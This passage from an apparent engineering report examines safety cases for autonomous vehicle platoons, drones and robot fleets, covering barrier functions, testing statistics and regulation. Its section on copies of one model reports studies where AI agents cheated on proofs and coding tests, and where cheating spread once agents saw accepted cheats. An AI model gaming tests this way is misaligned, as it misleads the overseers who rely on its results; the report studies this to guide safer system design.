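The example also ignores braking. Suppose heavy loads limit each robot to braking at 0.2 m/s². If they are 5 metres apart and approaching at 2 m/s, they need 5 metres to stop and have only 4. At that moment they are exactly at the limit. But the limit then falls by 1 m/s each second, and even if both robots brake fully, their closing speed falls by only 0.4 m/s each second. They break the inequality immediately afterwards whatever they do, so $h=d-1$ is not a valid barrier function for these robots. A better function takes account of the braking rate $b$ and limits the closing speed to

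$$\sqrt{4b\,(d-1)},$$

or 1.8 m/s in this case. It is the stopping-distance calculation from road platoons in another form.

The inequality often serves as a filter. A planner proposes a command, and the filter replaces it with the closest one that satisfies the inequality. This changes the planner's command only as much as necessary, unlike switching to a trusted controller. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) describes tests on mixed fleets of uncrewed boats, some of which ran learned behaviours inside such a filter. The filter prevented collisions, although one boat made several sharp turns before it turned round.

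### Learning the barrier

Writing a barrier function by hand is hard when a robot has many neighbours. Each pair of robots has its own limit, and a robot with others on several sides may have no command that satisfies every limit. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) trains one neural network to calculate the barrier function $h$ from whichever neighbours are in range, and a second to output the commands.

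GCBF+ improved the method and proved a more general theorem. Under the theorem, a team of any size that starts safe stays safe if the function satisfies the barrier inequality for every robot in every state and every robot uses a controller that keeps to the inequality. The theorem does not establish that a network trained on examples satisfies the inequality everywhere, which Zhang and colleagues consider difficult, if not impossible, to verify.

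This is because, for most of the simulated machines, their training method labels a state safe if the current controller avoids collisions for the next 32 steps, or about one second. It can therefore label a state safe even when a collision two seconds away is already unavoidable.

The networks were trained on eight robots and tested in simulation on up to 1,024. In the largest teams, more than 80% of the robots avoided collisions. This was better than the competing methods, but it still means up to 200 robots could collide in a run of about two minutes. In less crowded tests with 1,024 robots and 128 obstacles, more than 98% reached their goals safely. A hand-written barrier that allowed for braking limits kept close to 100% of the robots safe, but many of them never reached their goals.

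The hardware results look better. Six small drones exchanged places without a collision in 32 trials, and in eight more around large obstacles. However, a system that had a collision in one trial in 50 would still complete 32 trials without one about half the time. The trials also did not test separate computers working from separate views of the scene, because one laptop calculated the commands for all the drones.

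Later methods relax some of the assumptions. In *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) train robots without a mathematical model of how the robots move. Nearly all the robots stayed safe in simulated teams of three, five and seven. The guarantee again requires the inequality to hold in every state, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to achieve by learning.

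*Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves safety for a team among neighbours it does not control, such as a forklift with a human driver, and illustrates the result in simulation. *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets members join or leave and guarantees that the group can recover if the change leaves it temporarily unsafe. Ohnemus and colleagues tested the method on a platoon of miniature race cars. It would suit the three trucks, although the front truck might still brake before the rear one had dropped back.

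*A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) proves a guarantee for an exact function, then approximates that function with a neural network. The network can overestimate or underestimate the function, so the guarantee does not carry over, although the measured collision rate is of the same order as with an exact distance-based barrier. A network trained never to overestimate the safety margin could restore the guarantee, but the vehicles would fly more cautiously.

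In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a single delivery robot with a learned barrier completed ten obstacle courses without a collision. The best planner without the barrier completed seven. The barrier value sometimes fell slightly below zero, where no guarantee applies, but an extra margin around the obstacles prevented collisions. A safety case may therefore cite the ten runs as test evidence, but not as confirmation of a proof.

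### Language-model planners

A language model can turn an instruction such as "clear aisle 4 before the delivery arrives" into steps for each robot. In RoCo, a 2023 system by Mandi, Jain and Song, each robot arm has its own language model, and the models exchange messages to divide the work. Other software checks the proposed movements for collisions and sends any errors back to the models so they can try again. A conventional motion planner then calculates the paths.

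Several kinds of check can stand between a plan and the motors, and they catch different mistakes.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | A step that no robot can perform | A harmful plan made of permitted steps |
| Written safety rules | A pallet left in front of a fire exit, if a rule forbids it and the map shows the exit | Any harm that no rule covers |
| Motion planning | A route too narrow for the load | A person who steps into the route later |
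| Barrier filter | Two robots about to collide | A pallet set down gently in the wrong place |

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues presented in 2025, automates the second check for a single robot. A protected language model turns general rules into precise constraints for the robot's surroundings, and software then alters any plan that violates them. In tests with prompts designed to cause harm, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from 92% to under 2.5%. Even a rate near 2.5% is far too high for a safety function. The rules for a team would also have to cover combinations of plans. For example, two robots may each have permission to park in an aisle, but people can't get past if both park there.

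*Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) combines a learned planner, which is not a language model, with a GCBF+ controller. The planner works from requirements with explicit times, and the controller beneath it keeps the robots apart. The tests of larger teams leave out obstacles because the controller is known to deadlock around them. Collision checks can therefore make a plan safe but also prevent the robots from finishing it.

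Plans also go out of date. If a language model takes 3 seconds to answer, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 6 metres in that time. The final checks therefore have to use current positions, and the robot needs a safe fallback if the plan fails them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping may be wrong for a robot that is balancing or holding a load.

### Copies of one model

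A group is safer if one member can make up for another's mistake, but robots that run the same model may all make the same mistake. If glare from the floor makes one robot misread a junction, it may well mislead the others too. This is a common-cause failure, since the mistake comes from the training the robots share.

Copies of a language model do not always make the same choice, because they have different views and their output is partly random. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment in which one software agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem and make an unproven conjecture trivially true. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the agents had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. A safety case therefore needs measurements of how often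 copies fail together, both when they face the same scene and when they can read one another's work.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how shared work affected cheating in 17 experiments with about 20,000 software agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the test and required agents to report a task they could not complete. In the main model tested, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, and 4% among those that saw only honest work. If four agents acted independently, all four would cheat in about one in 42,000 trials at the 7% rate and in 78% of trials at the 94% rate.

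An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but this helped only partly, because 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. A warning from an honest agent reduced cheating to 20% when the system had not labelled the cheat, but only to 82% when the system had accepted it. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

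The percentages do not predict how often robots would break a rule, because these agents wrote code and did not control machines, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A brake controller that reads no shared record cannot copy anything from one, but the risk is more plausible for planners that read such records. Suppose warehouse robots must scan a shelf before loading it, and one robot with a broken scanner records a scan it never made. If the system accepts the job, planners on other robots may treat the false entry as an example to follow.

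Tests of one robot would miss this, so engineers should also test each planner with records that contain accepted violations. The system should accept a job only on evidence the planner cannot write itself, such as a reading from a separate sensor on the shelf.

Using different language models in one team would make shared errors less likely, but it could also bring back the conflicts that Li and colleagues found between robots with different rules. A reasonable compromise is to let the robots plan with different models but have them all enforce the same simple, hand-written barrier. Because a mistake in that barrier would affect the whole team, the barrier needs stronger evidence than any other part of the system.

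## How much testing and operating experience can prove

The fifth premise of the safety case is that the evidence is strong enough for the level of risk claimed. Operators often cite a record of accident-free runs. Such a record can establish a statistical upper limit on the accident rate, but for a new kind of agent group that limit is usually far too high to support the claim.

### The rule of three

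Suppose every run has the same probability $p$ of an accident and no run affects another. The probability that $n$ runs all pass without an accident is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest accident rate that fits reasonably well with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad n\ln(1-p)\approx-3,\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. If the true rate were above $3/n$, fewer than 5% of such trials would end without an accident, so statisticians call $3/n$ the 95% upper bound.

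Богданов gives no accident figures for the Krasnoyarsk Railway's 7,351 virtually coupled freight trains. If none had an accident, the upper bound on the accident rate is about 4 in 10,000 per run. If the railway counted both trains of each pair, there were only about 3,700 coupled runs, and the bound rises to about 8 in 10,000.

Safety integrity level 4 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. If each of the 7,351 runs lasted ten hours, the bound is one accident in about 24,500 hours, about 4,000 times the level 4 rate. Lowering the bound to the level 4 rate would take 300 million accident-free hours, or about 3,400 years at the railway's present pace. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) sets a stricter design target of one failure in a billion operating hours for electronic functions whose failure could lead directly to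 an accident with several deaths.

Even this comparison makes the record look better than it is, because most dangerous failures do not cause an accident. Short notes in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* that British railways had about one accident for every 500 occasions on which a train passed a red signal and could have caused one. He counted 710 million hours of service by level 4 signalling equipment, with no known accident caused by its failure. Assuming 100 to 1,000 dangerous failures per accident, he could support a claim of no better than one dangerous failure per 1 million to 10 million hours. He suspects that fuller records would bring the figure close to the rate level 4 requires.

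The Krasnoyarsk trains also ran kilometres apart, so even a much longer record would provide little evidence about trains 50 metres apart.

### Why more testing does not close the gap

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. If testers ran 10,000 copies at the same time, they would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

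Fixing faults as they appear does not help enough either. The frequent faults appear first, so each later one takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from test data on six programs and estimated that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to expose the last fault that had to be removed.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by another route. If an observer knows nothing about a system except that it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

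$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A platoon that has driven for 10,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of driving the next 10,000 without one. Anyone who wants much more confidence than that needs other evidence.

### Why groups need more evidence

Take five trucks that can each be in one of four modes: normal platooning, adaptive cruise control, waiting for the driver, and stopping. They form ten pairs, and the radio link between each pair may be working, slow or lost. The number of combinations is

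$$4^5\times3^{10}=1{,}024\times59{,}049\approx60\text{ million}.$$

Testing each combination for one minute would take 115 years. Adding a sixth truck raises the number of combinations to about 59 billion, before counting differences in brakes, loads or the order of the trucks. Designers can make the group easier to test by removing connections. If each of the five trucks receives messages only from the one ahead, there are four links and 82,944 combinations, which would take 58 days to test at the same rate.

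Ordinary driving repeats a few of these combinations and hardly ever reaches the rest. A long record may contain no case where two links fail while a third truck is waiting for its driver.

The rule of three also assumes independent runs, and runs of one software version under shared conditions are not independent. Suppose a fleet's software fails whenever a certain roadside transmitter is on, which happens one day in 300. The operator makes 100 runs a day for 30 days. The transmitter has a 90% chance of staying off all month, in which case the operator would calculate a bound of 1 in 1,000 per run from 3,000 clean runs, although the true long-term rate is 1 in 300. Because all the runs on one day succeed or fail together, the month amounts to 30 trials, and the bound should be about 10%.

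Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found cases in which running without any failure gives less confidence than running with a few. This can happen because we would also expect an unbroken series of successes from tests that keep repeating the same easy conditions.

Giving each truck different software would not make the trucks' failures independent. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every programmer.

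### What targeted tests recover

Testers can save time by creating difficult situations on purpose. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) compares this with simply driving and shows that neither method always finds more faults.

Suppose testers divide a platoon's situations into ten kinds and test each kind 100 times. One kind, a car cutting in on ice, makes up one in 1,000 situations on the road, and the platoon fails in 1% of such cases. The tests have a 63% chance of revealing this fault, while 1,000 situations met on the road have about a 1% chance. Now suppose the fault instead affects 1% of steady-following situations, which make up 90% of those on the road. The tests again have a 63% chance of revealing it, but 1,000 situations met on the road would almost certainly do so.

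To calculate the overall risk from test results, testers have to multiply the failure rate in each kind of situation by how often that kind occurs, then add up the products. Zhao and colleagues point out that without those frequencies, nobody knows how much risk remains, even after the tests have covered every kind of situation.

The outdoor drone test by Phillips and colleagues, in which the drones avoided all 140 impending collisions, shows how much time testing can save compared with waiting for conflicts in service. If those cases were independent, the rule of three puts the chance of failing to avoid a collision below about 2%, with 95% confidence. If a drone in ordinary service meets such a conflict once in 1,000 flying hours, the upper bound on its collision rate is one in about 47,000 hours. Collecting 140 conflicts in service would have taken about 140,000 hours. The saving depends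 on conflicts in service being no harder to avoid than those in the test.

Combinatorial coverage reduces the number of combinations that must be tested. For the five trucks, a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pairing of two settings, such as "truck 2 is stopping" with "the link between trucks 3 and 4 is lost". These tests may miss failures that need three settings at once, such as the collision in the three-truck example, which required a front truck with strong brakes, a rear truck with weak ones, and no truck between them.

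Rare-event simulation makes unusual conditions more frequent than they really are, then corrects for this by giving the resulting events less weight. Suppose a platoon's radio fails on one trip in 10,000, and engineers simulate 100,000 trips with the failure rate raised to one trip in 10. If 50 of the trips with a failed radio end in a collision, each counts as a thousandth of a collision, because the simulation made radio failure 1,000 times too frequent. The estimated rate of such collisions is therefore one in 2 million trips. An ordinary simulation would need about 2 million trips to produce one. But if the radio really fails on one trip in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low.

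In fault injection, testers cause the fault themselves and observe what the group does, as in the swarm simulations described earlier. *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024) applies this to platoons that receive false data. Each simulated run ends with an emergency stop by the leader, and the study counts collisions during the attack separately from those during the stop. Counting them separately is useful because an attack may cause no collision itself but leave the trucks too close together to stop safely. In another experiment, vehicles detect an attack and rearrange the platoon to isolate its source. Such tests measure how a group copes with a fault, but engineers need service records to know how often the fault occurs.

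### Checking the simulator

Computers can now simulate far more driving than any fleet could do. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the doubt is then whether the test equipment is accurate and whether the software judges each run correctly. For instance, the simulator used in *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)* (2017) could not reliably model chain collisions, so the study recorded only the first collision in each run and cannot show how many vehicles would pile up.

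Zhao and colleagues propose comparing failure rates in real and simulated tests, and illustrate the method with invented figures. A vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 real situations (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but they have only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises their confidence to 91%. After they improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and meets the 95% requirement. They then run it 50,000 times and estimate a near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

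That narrow range applies only to the simulator. The 500 real situations are compatible with rates from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and a simulator adjusted to match them may reproduce peculiarities of that sample. The totals may also match even though the simulated and real near misses are of different kinds.

Comparing a simulator's results with real runs can't show whether it predicts rare accidents correctly. A few hundred real runs will probably contain no such accidents, so a simulator in which vehicles can never crash would match their accident count. Engineers therefore have to check the simulator's parts against measurements, such as braking distances on wet roads and the length of gaps in radio reception.

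### Combining different kinds of evidence

Proofs, simulations and physical tests have different weaknesses, so engineers can use each to check the others. Researchers call this corroborative verification. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes its use on a robot that assembles a table with a person. Before the robot hands over a table leg, the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure must all be right. If a proof shows that the robot never lets go too early but a simulated robot does, either the model behind the proof or the simulation is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence when both methods share an assumption, for example about how firmly a person grips.

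Assessors can combine evidence numerically through Bayesian updating, in which they state how confident they are before a test and use the result to revise that confidence. A full calculation needs a probability for every possible accident rate, and few assessors could justify such detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is at most one accident in a million trips", and the method finds the least favourable set of probabilities that fits the statement.

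Suppose an assessor holds exactly that belief about a platoon, and the regulator will accept up to one accident in 10,000 trips. For a clean record, the least favourable case is a 90% chance that the rate is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is just above one in 10,000. A platoon with the lower rate gets through 10,000 trips without an accident with probability 0.99, and one with the higher rate with probability 0.37. After 10,000 clean trips, the assessor's confidence that the platoon is acceptable is

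$$\frac{0.9\times0.99}{0.9\times0.99+0.1\times0.37}\approx0.96.$$

By the rule of three, the same claim would need 30,000 accident-free trips. An assessor who started at 50% would have reached only 73%. One accident in the 10,000 trips would leave the first assessor at 19% or less.

The result therefore depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how far driverless cars must travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). Classical statistics gives 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, and one who is only 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

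A starting figure of 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all of $n$ earlier projects, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Reaching 90% therefore takes eight earlier successes, each with a record long enough to show that the system succeeded.

Software updates weaken the evidence further. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Zhao and colleagues let the old version's miles count toward the new one when there is reason to think the new one is no worse. If that is certain, all 69 million miles count. At 99% confidence, the new version needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs another 170 million, more than the old version needed.

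Even a deliberately cautious calculation can produce dangerously optimistic results if the records count failures without giving their type. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows this for a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a vehicle's driving, and which can fail by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene. Platoon operators should therefore record needless braking and missed braking separately.

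### The dispute over numbers

Specialists disagree about whether a safety case should put a number on confidence. Littlewood and Strigini report in their 2011 article that some practitioners they respect firmly oppose it. These critics think that nobody can measure the probability of a design fault and that trying tempts companies to deceive themselves. Standards do not settle the question. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for level 4 software but also warns that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

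*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that some doubt about a safety claim is nearly always unavoidable and needs formal treatment. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a platoon crashes on fewer than one trip in a million. If the assessor can say nothing about the other 1%, the chance of a crash on the next trip could be as high as about 1%. A safety case that gave only the one-in-a-million figure would leave out almost all of that possible risk.

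A company can choose 90% because it gives a convenient answer, as critics rightly say. But a company that leaves the number out is still making the judgement, and a written figure at least lets a reviewer ask which eight projects support it. The number is more useful for finding the assumption that matters most than as a final score.

Operators can also introduce a system gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a small early deployment limits the possible harm while its record builds confidence for a larger one. A platoon operator might start with 40-metre gaps between trucks and later reduce them to 30 metres. The operator could still use the earlier record to estimate how often radio messages go missing, but would need new evidence that the trucks can stop in the shorter gap.

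## Who approves the group and who answers for it

The sixth premise of the safety case is that some organisation must decide whether the evidence is good enough and be able to stop the group if it isn't. SafeCOP's partners started from the view that there is usually no such organisation. They wrote that when machines from several owners cooperate by radio, no single party has overall responsibility, and that existing certification practice does not deal with this adequately. This is true of road platoons, but some other sectors come closer to naming a responsible party.

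| Sector | What needs approval | Who holds it | Does any rule address the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, UN and EU | A vehicle type | The manufacturer | Hardly |
| Road, US | Nothing before sale | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | Some state laws on following distance |
| Rail, EU | Vehicles, and significant changes to the railway | The applicant for the vehicle, and the company proposing the change | Yes, but not for virtual coupling |
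| Drones, EU and US | Mainly the operation | The operator | Partly |
| Robots, EU | A machine or an assembly of machines | Whoever builds the machine or assembly | Yes, if the machines work under common control |

### Road vehicles

Under type approval, a government authority examines a new model and its documents, and the manufacturer may then sell identical vehicles. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must test their systems rigorously, submit their safety management to audit, monitor vehicles in service and record data. China, the EU, Britain, the US, Canada and Japan developed a companion text that countries without type approval can also adopt (Xinhua, *China co-develops first global technical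 regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026). The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

These rules make each manufacturer responsible for its own vehicles. A 2019 EU regulation defines platooning and provides for a common data format for mixed-brand platoons, but no such format appears to be in force. The format would standardise braking messages but would not limit how hard the sender may brake.

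In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. The standards do not yet test how well a computer drives. In September 2026 the Transportation Department published a strategy that includes "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency", according to the department's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. Fischer (2026) points out in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the strategy creates no obligations. NHTSA is still preparing an advance notice, the step before a formal proposal, about the competency standards, and its planned guidance on wireless software updates will be voluntary. Lockridge (2026) reports in *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking* that another federal agency is drafting rules on the operation, inspection,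 repair and maintenance of automated trucks.

None of the measures Fischer lists concerns vehicles acting as a group. Under the strategy, automated vehicles should drive safely on existing roads without waiting for investment in radio links. That is sensible for a single truck, but a platoon with short gaps needs its radio link. The competency standards may not help much either. NHTSA notes that federal law requires them to be objective, and an objective test of how a truck behaves with every partner it might meet would be hard to write.

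Traffic laws are the rules that affect platoons most directly. German law requires heavy trucks on motorways to stay 50 metres apart above 50 km/h. Many US states set a fixed minimum for trucks or forbid following more closely than is "reasonable and prudent". Several exempt platoons, and one of them, Indiana, which includes part of the Interstate 70 route, requires the operator to file a plan for approval first. An official who reviews such a plan at least considers the group. But the exemption only makes a short gap legal, and the official may have no evidence about the trucks' brakes.

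State officials accept federal control of vehicle design but want states to remain the primary authorities on the rules of the road, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Transportation Secretary asked for mandatory safety management systems and a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. Overriding state law would take an act of Congress, as the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* explains. NHTSA has also started a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of the engineering society SAE to develop performance standards.

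ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 fill part of this gap for single vehicles. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment of the safety case. But ISO 26262 applies to systems that perform a function at the level of one vehicle, and no federal rule requires US companies to follow any of the three standards.

### What 93% of a safety case can mean

Kodiak's safety case therefore doesn't need a regulator's approval. In September 2026, the company announced that 93% of the case's claims and evidence were "materially complete" (Kodiak AI (2026)). Kodiak itself decides which items count as complete (Heavy Duty Trucking).

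A percentage of this kind depends on how the engineers divide the argument. Suppose a safety case has 100 items, of which 93 are complete. If the engineers split 20 of the completed items into three each, the case has 140 items, of which 133 are complete. The score rises from 93% to 95% without any new evidence about the truck.

The top claim also depends on every item, so completing some of them doesn't establish partial safety. If the only missing item is the evidence that the truck stops safely after its main computer fails, the case is 99% complete but does not yet justify removing the driver.

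Kodiak's remaining work in September was mostly final verification and validation, the stage at which a test may show that a finished claim is false. A strict measure would fall if that happened. The published figures have only risen, from 84% in February to 91% in July, 93% in August and 99% by the end of October; *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (中财网, 2026) reports the last figure. The tests may have gone well, or claims may still be counted as finished after a test shows they are false. To judge the risk, a reader would need to know which claims are still open, how many have been reopened, and who outside the company has reviewed the rest.

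By the end of September, 37 Kodiak customer trucks had done about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico. If none of that time included a serious accident, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the serious accident rate of about one per 19,000 hours. The trucks there drive more slowly than on a motorway, and Kodiak rightly writes a separate safety case for each operating environment. A platoon of Kodiak trucks would need its own safety case for the same reason.

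### Railways

In European railways, the EU's common safety method for risk assessment can cover a whole system. The company that wants to change the railway first decides whether the change is significant. The criteria include novelty, complexity and the consequences of failure, so virtual coupling would count as significant. The company then lists the hazards and shows that each is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one already in accepted use, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent body assesses the work, but the company remains responsible for it.

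The company cannot rely on existing codes of practice for virtual coupling at relative braking distance, because they assume that the following train can stop even if the train ahead stops instantly. The comparison with mechanically coupled trains is convincing only for gaps of a few metres, so for longer gaps the company would have to estimate the risk.

The evidence is organised by two standards: EN 50126, which covers the life of a railway system from concept to decommissioning, and EN 50129, which sets out the safety case for electronic signalling. EN 50129 allows separate safety cases for a product, a general kind of use and a particular installation, with each passing conditions on to the next. The first could cover the radio unit, the second its use between two classes of train, and the third a named line with its gradients and junctions. This three-part structure is about as close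 as any current standard comes to what a group needs.

Trains that cross borders must also meet the EU's technical specifications for interoperability. These define how a train communicates with the trackside equipment but include no message from one train to another. A virtually coupled formation would need new clauses on at least four matters:

- the content, timing and integrity of messages between trains;
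- whether the control centre gives permission to proceed to the formation or to each train;
- the procedure for joining and separating, including who decides when points may move;
- an upper limit on how hard each train may brake.

To protect the track, passenger trains and locomotives may not brake at more than an average of 2.5 m/s² with all brakes in use. If the follower that needs 1,657 metres to stop from 160 km/h can assume only that the leader obeys this limit, it must still stay about 1,260 metres behind. The gap of 246 metres is enough only if the leader brakes at no more than 0.70 m/s², which no general specification guarantees.

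In *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, Foreste and Viacava (2024) analysed automatic driving for ordinary trains as part of the Europe's Rail programme. They gave credit to existing safeguards, such as automatic train protection, and assumed that these were fully independent of the new functions. Virtual coupling would weaken that assumption, because the follower's speed limit would depend on messages from the leader. Even without virtual coupling, they could not confirm that the lowest integrity level, which the designers had assumed for the driving module, was adequate. The procedures for coupling and uncoupling were still unresolved.

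Foreste and Viacava also report that an earlier project had identified some of the same safety problems, but its analysts had little contact with the designers beyond handing over a list of hazards. The problems were still unresolved in a later version of the specification. Foreste and Viacava did not know whether anyone had planned the work of putting their own findings into the next version. This happened within a programme that has a common budget and common management, which rival truck makers do not have.

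### Drones

European aviation authorities approve the operation as well as, or instead of, the aircraft. For medium-risk drone flights, the operator carries out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The operator rates the danger to people on the ground based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and the danger to other aircraft based on the airspace the drone will use. These two ratings determine which of six assurance levels applies. The level sets how strong the evidence must be on matters such as design, maintenance and crew training. The national authority then authorises the operator to carry out that operation.

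This suits a group because the approval covers the ground crew and its procedures, where the trouble in Orlando began. However, the ground-risk table has no entry for the number of drones. If one drone comes down uncontrolled once in 100,000 flying hours, a show with 500 drones would have one come down about every 200 hours. This assumes that the drones fail independently, which they did not in Orlando.

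In the US, nobody may control more than one small drone at a time without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A waiver for a light show covers a particular operator's way of flying many drones together, and the FAA can withdraw it. Few other approvals in any sector are required only because machines operate as a group.

A proposed rule, Part 108, would replace case-by-case permission for drones that fly out of their operator's sight. The FAA would give an operator a permit or certificate for its fleet, and a parcel-delivery permit would cover up to 100 active drones. Separately approved data services would help keep different operators' planned routes apart. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule was due on 7 December 2026 and was still under White House review on 3 December.

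The proposal also divides responsibility between drone operators and the pilots of crewed aircraft. In some circumstances, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone. This rule would settle who was at fault in a collision but might not prevent one, because the pilot may not be able to see a small drone in time and the drone may not detect the aircraft. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

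### Warehouse robots

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, treats several machines as one product if they are arranged and controlled so that they "function as an integral whole". Whoever builds this assembly is its manufacturer and must assess and declare the safety of the whole. A warehouse fleet under one central controller probably fits the definition, but robots from two makers that only share an aisle probably don't. In that case, responsibility for their interaction falls mainly on the employer, who must assess the risks of all the equipment its workers use.

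Under the regulation, someone who updates or otherwise changes a machine in a way its manufacturer did not foresee, and so creates a new hazard or a greater risk, takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part. Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, but an outside body must examine safety functions that rely on self-evolving behaviour through machine learning.

The international standards divide the work similarly. ISO 10218 has one part for makers of industrial robots and another for the integrator, the company that combines the robots into a working installation. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks and the areas in which they run. In a factory, then, the company that causes machines to interact can often be identified and has a legal duty, whereas a vehicle platoon that forms on a motorway has no integrator.

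### Three trucks and an overnight update

Suppose three trucks of different makes, owned by different hauliers, drive 11 metres apart at 80 km/h. Under a shared agreement, each maker has promised that its truck will never decelerate at more than 6 m/s², will announce its braking at once, and will brake at 5 m/s² or more within 0.1 seconds of a message. The rear truck needs a gap of 10.4 metres to avoid a collision, so it has about half a metre to spare.

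Overnight, the maker of the middle truck sends out an update that improves emergency braking to 7 m/s². In the morning, the front truck brakes hard for stationary traffic, and the middle truck brakes at its new rate. The rear truck brakes at 5 m/s² after 0.1 seconds, as promised, but it now needs a gap of 16.3 metres to stop safely behind the middle truck. It hits the middle truck at a relative speed of about 24 km/h.

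| Party | What it had promised | What it could have done that night |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the front truck | To stay within the braking limits; it did | Nothing, because it knew nothing of the update |
| Maker of the middle truck | The same; the update broke the upper limit | Held back the update, or barred the truck from platooning |
| Maker of the rear truck | To keep 11 metres and brake in time; it did | Required a longer gap behind any unknown software version |
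| The hauliers | To maintain their trucks | Left the platoon, if anyone had told them |
| Vehicle authority | That each truck met the rules for its type | Very little |
| Road authority | That platoons could use the road | Suspended platooning, if anyone had told it |

The vehicle authority has weak grounds to act even if the maker reports the update. European rules set a minimum braking performance but no maximum, so the middle truck now passes by a wider margin. After the collision, the authority could act against a vehicle that poses a serious risk, and in the US NHTSA could seek a recall. But the maker would reply that its truck has no defect, since it stops in a shorter distance than it did before the update. The defect is in the combination of trucks, and nobody holds an approval for that combination, so there is none to withdraw.

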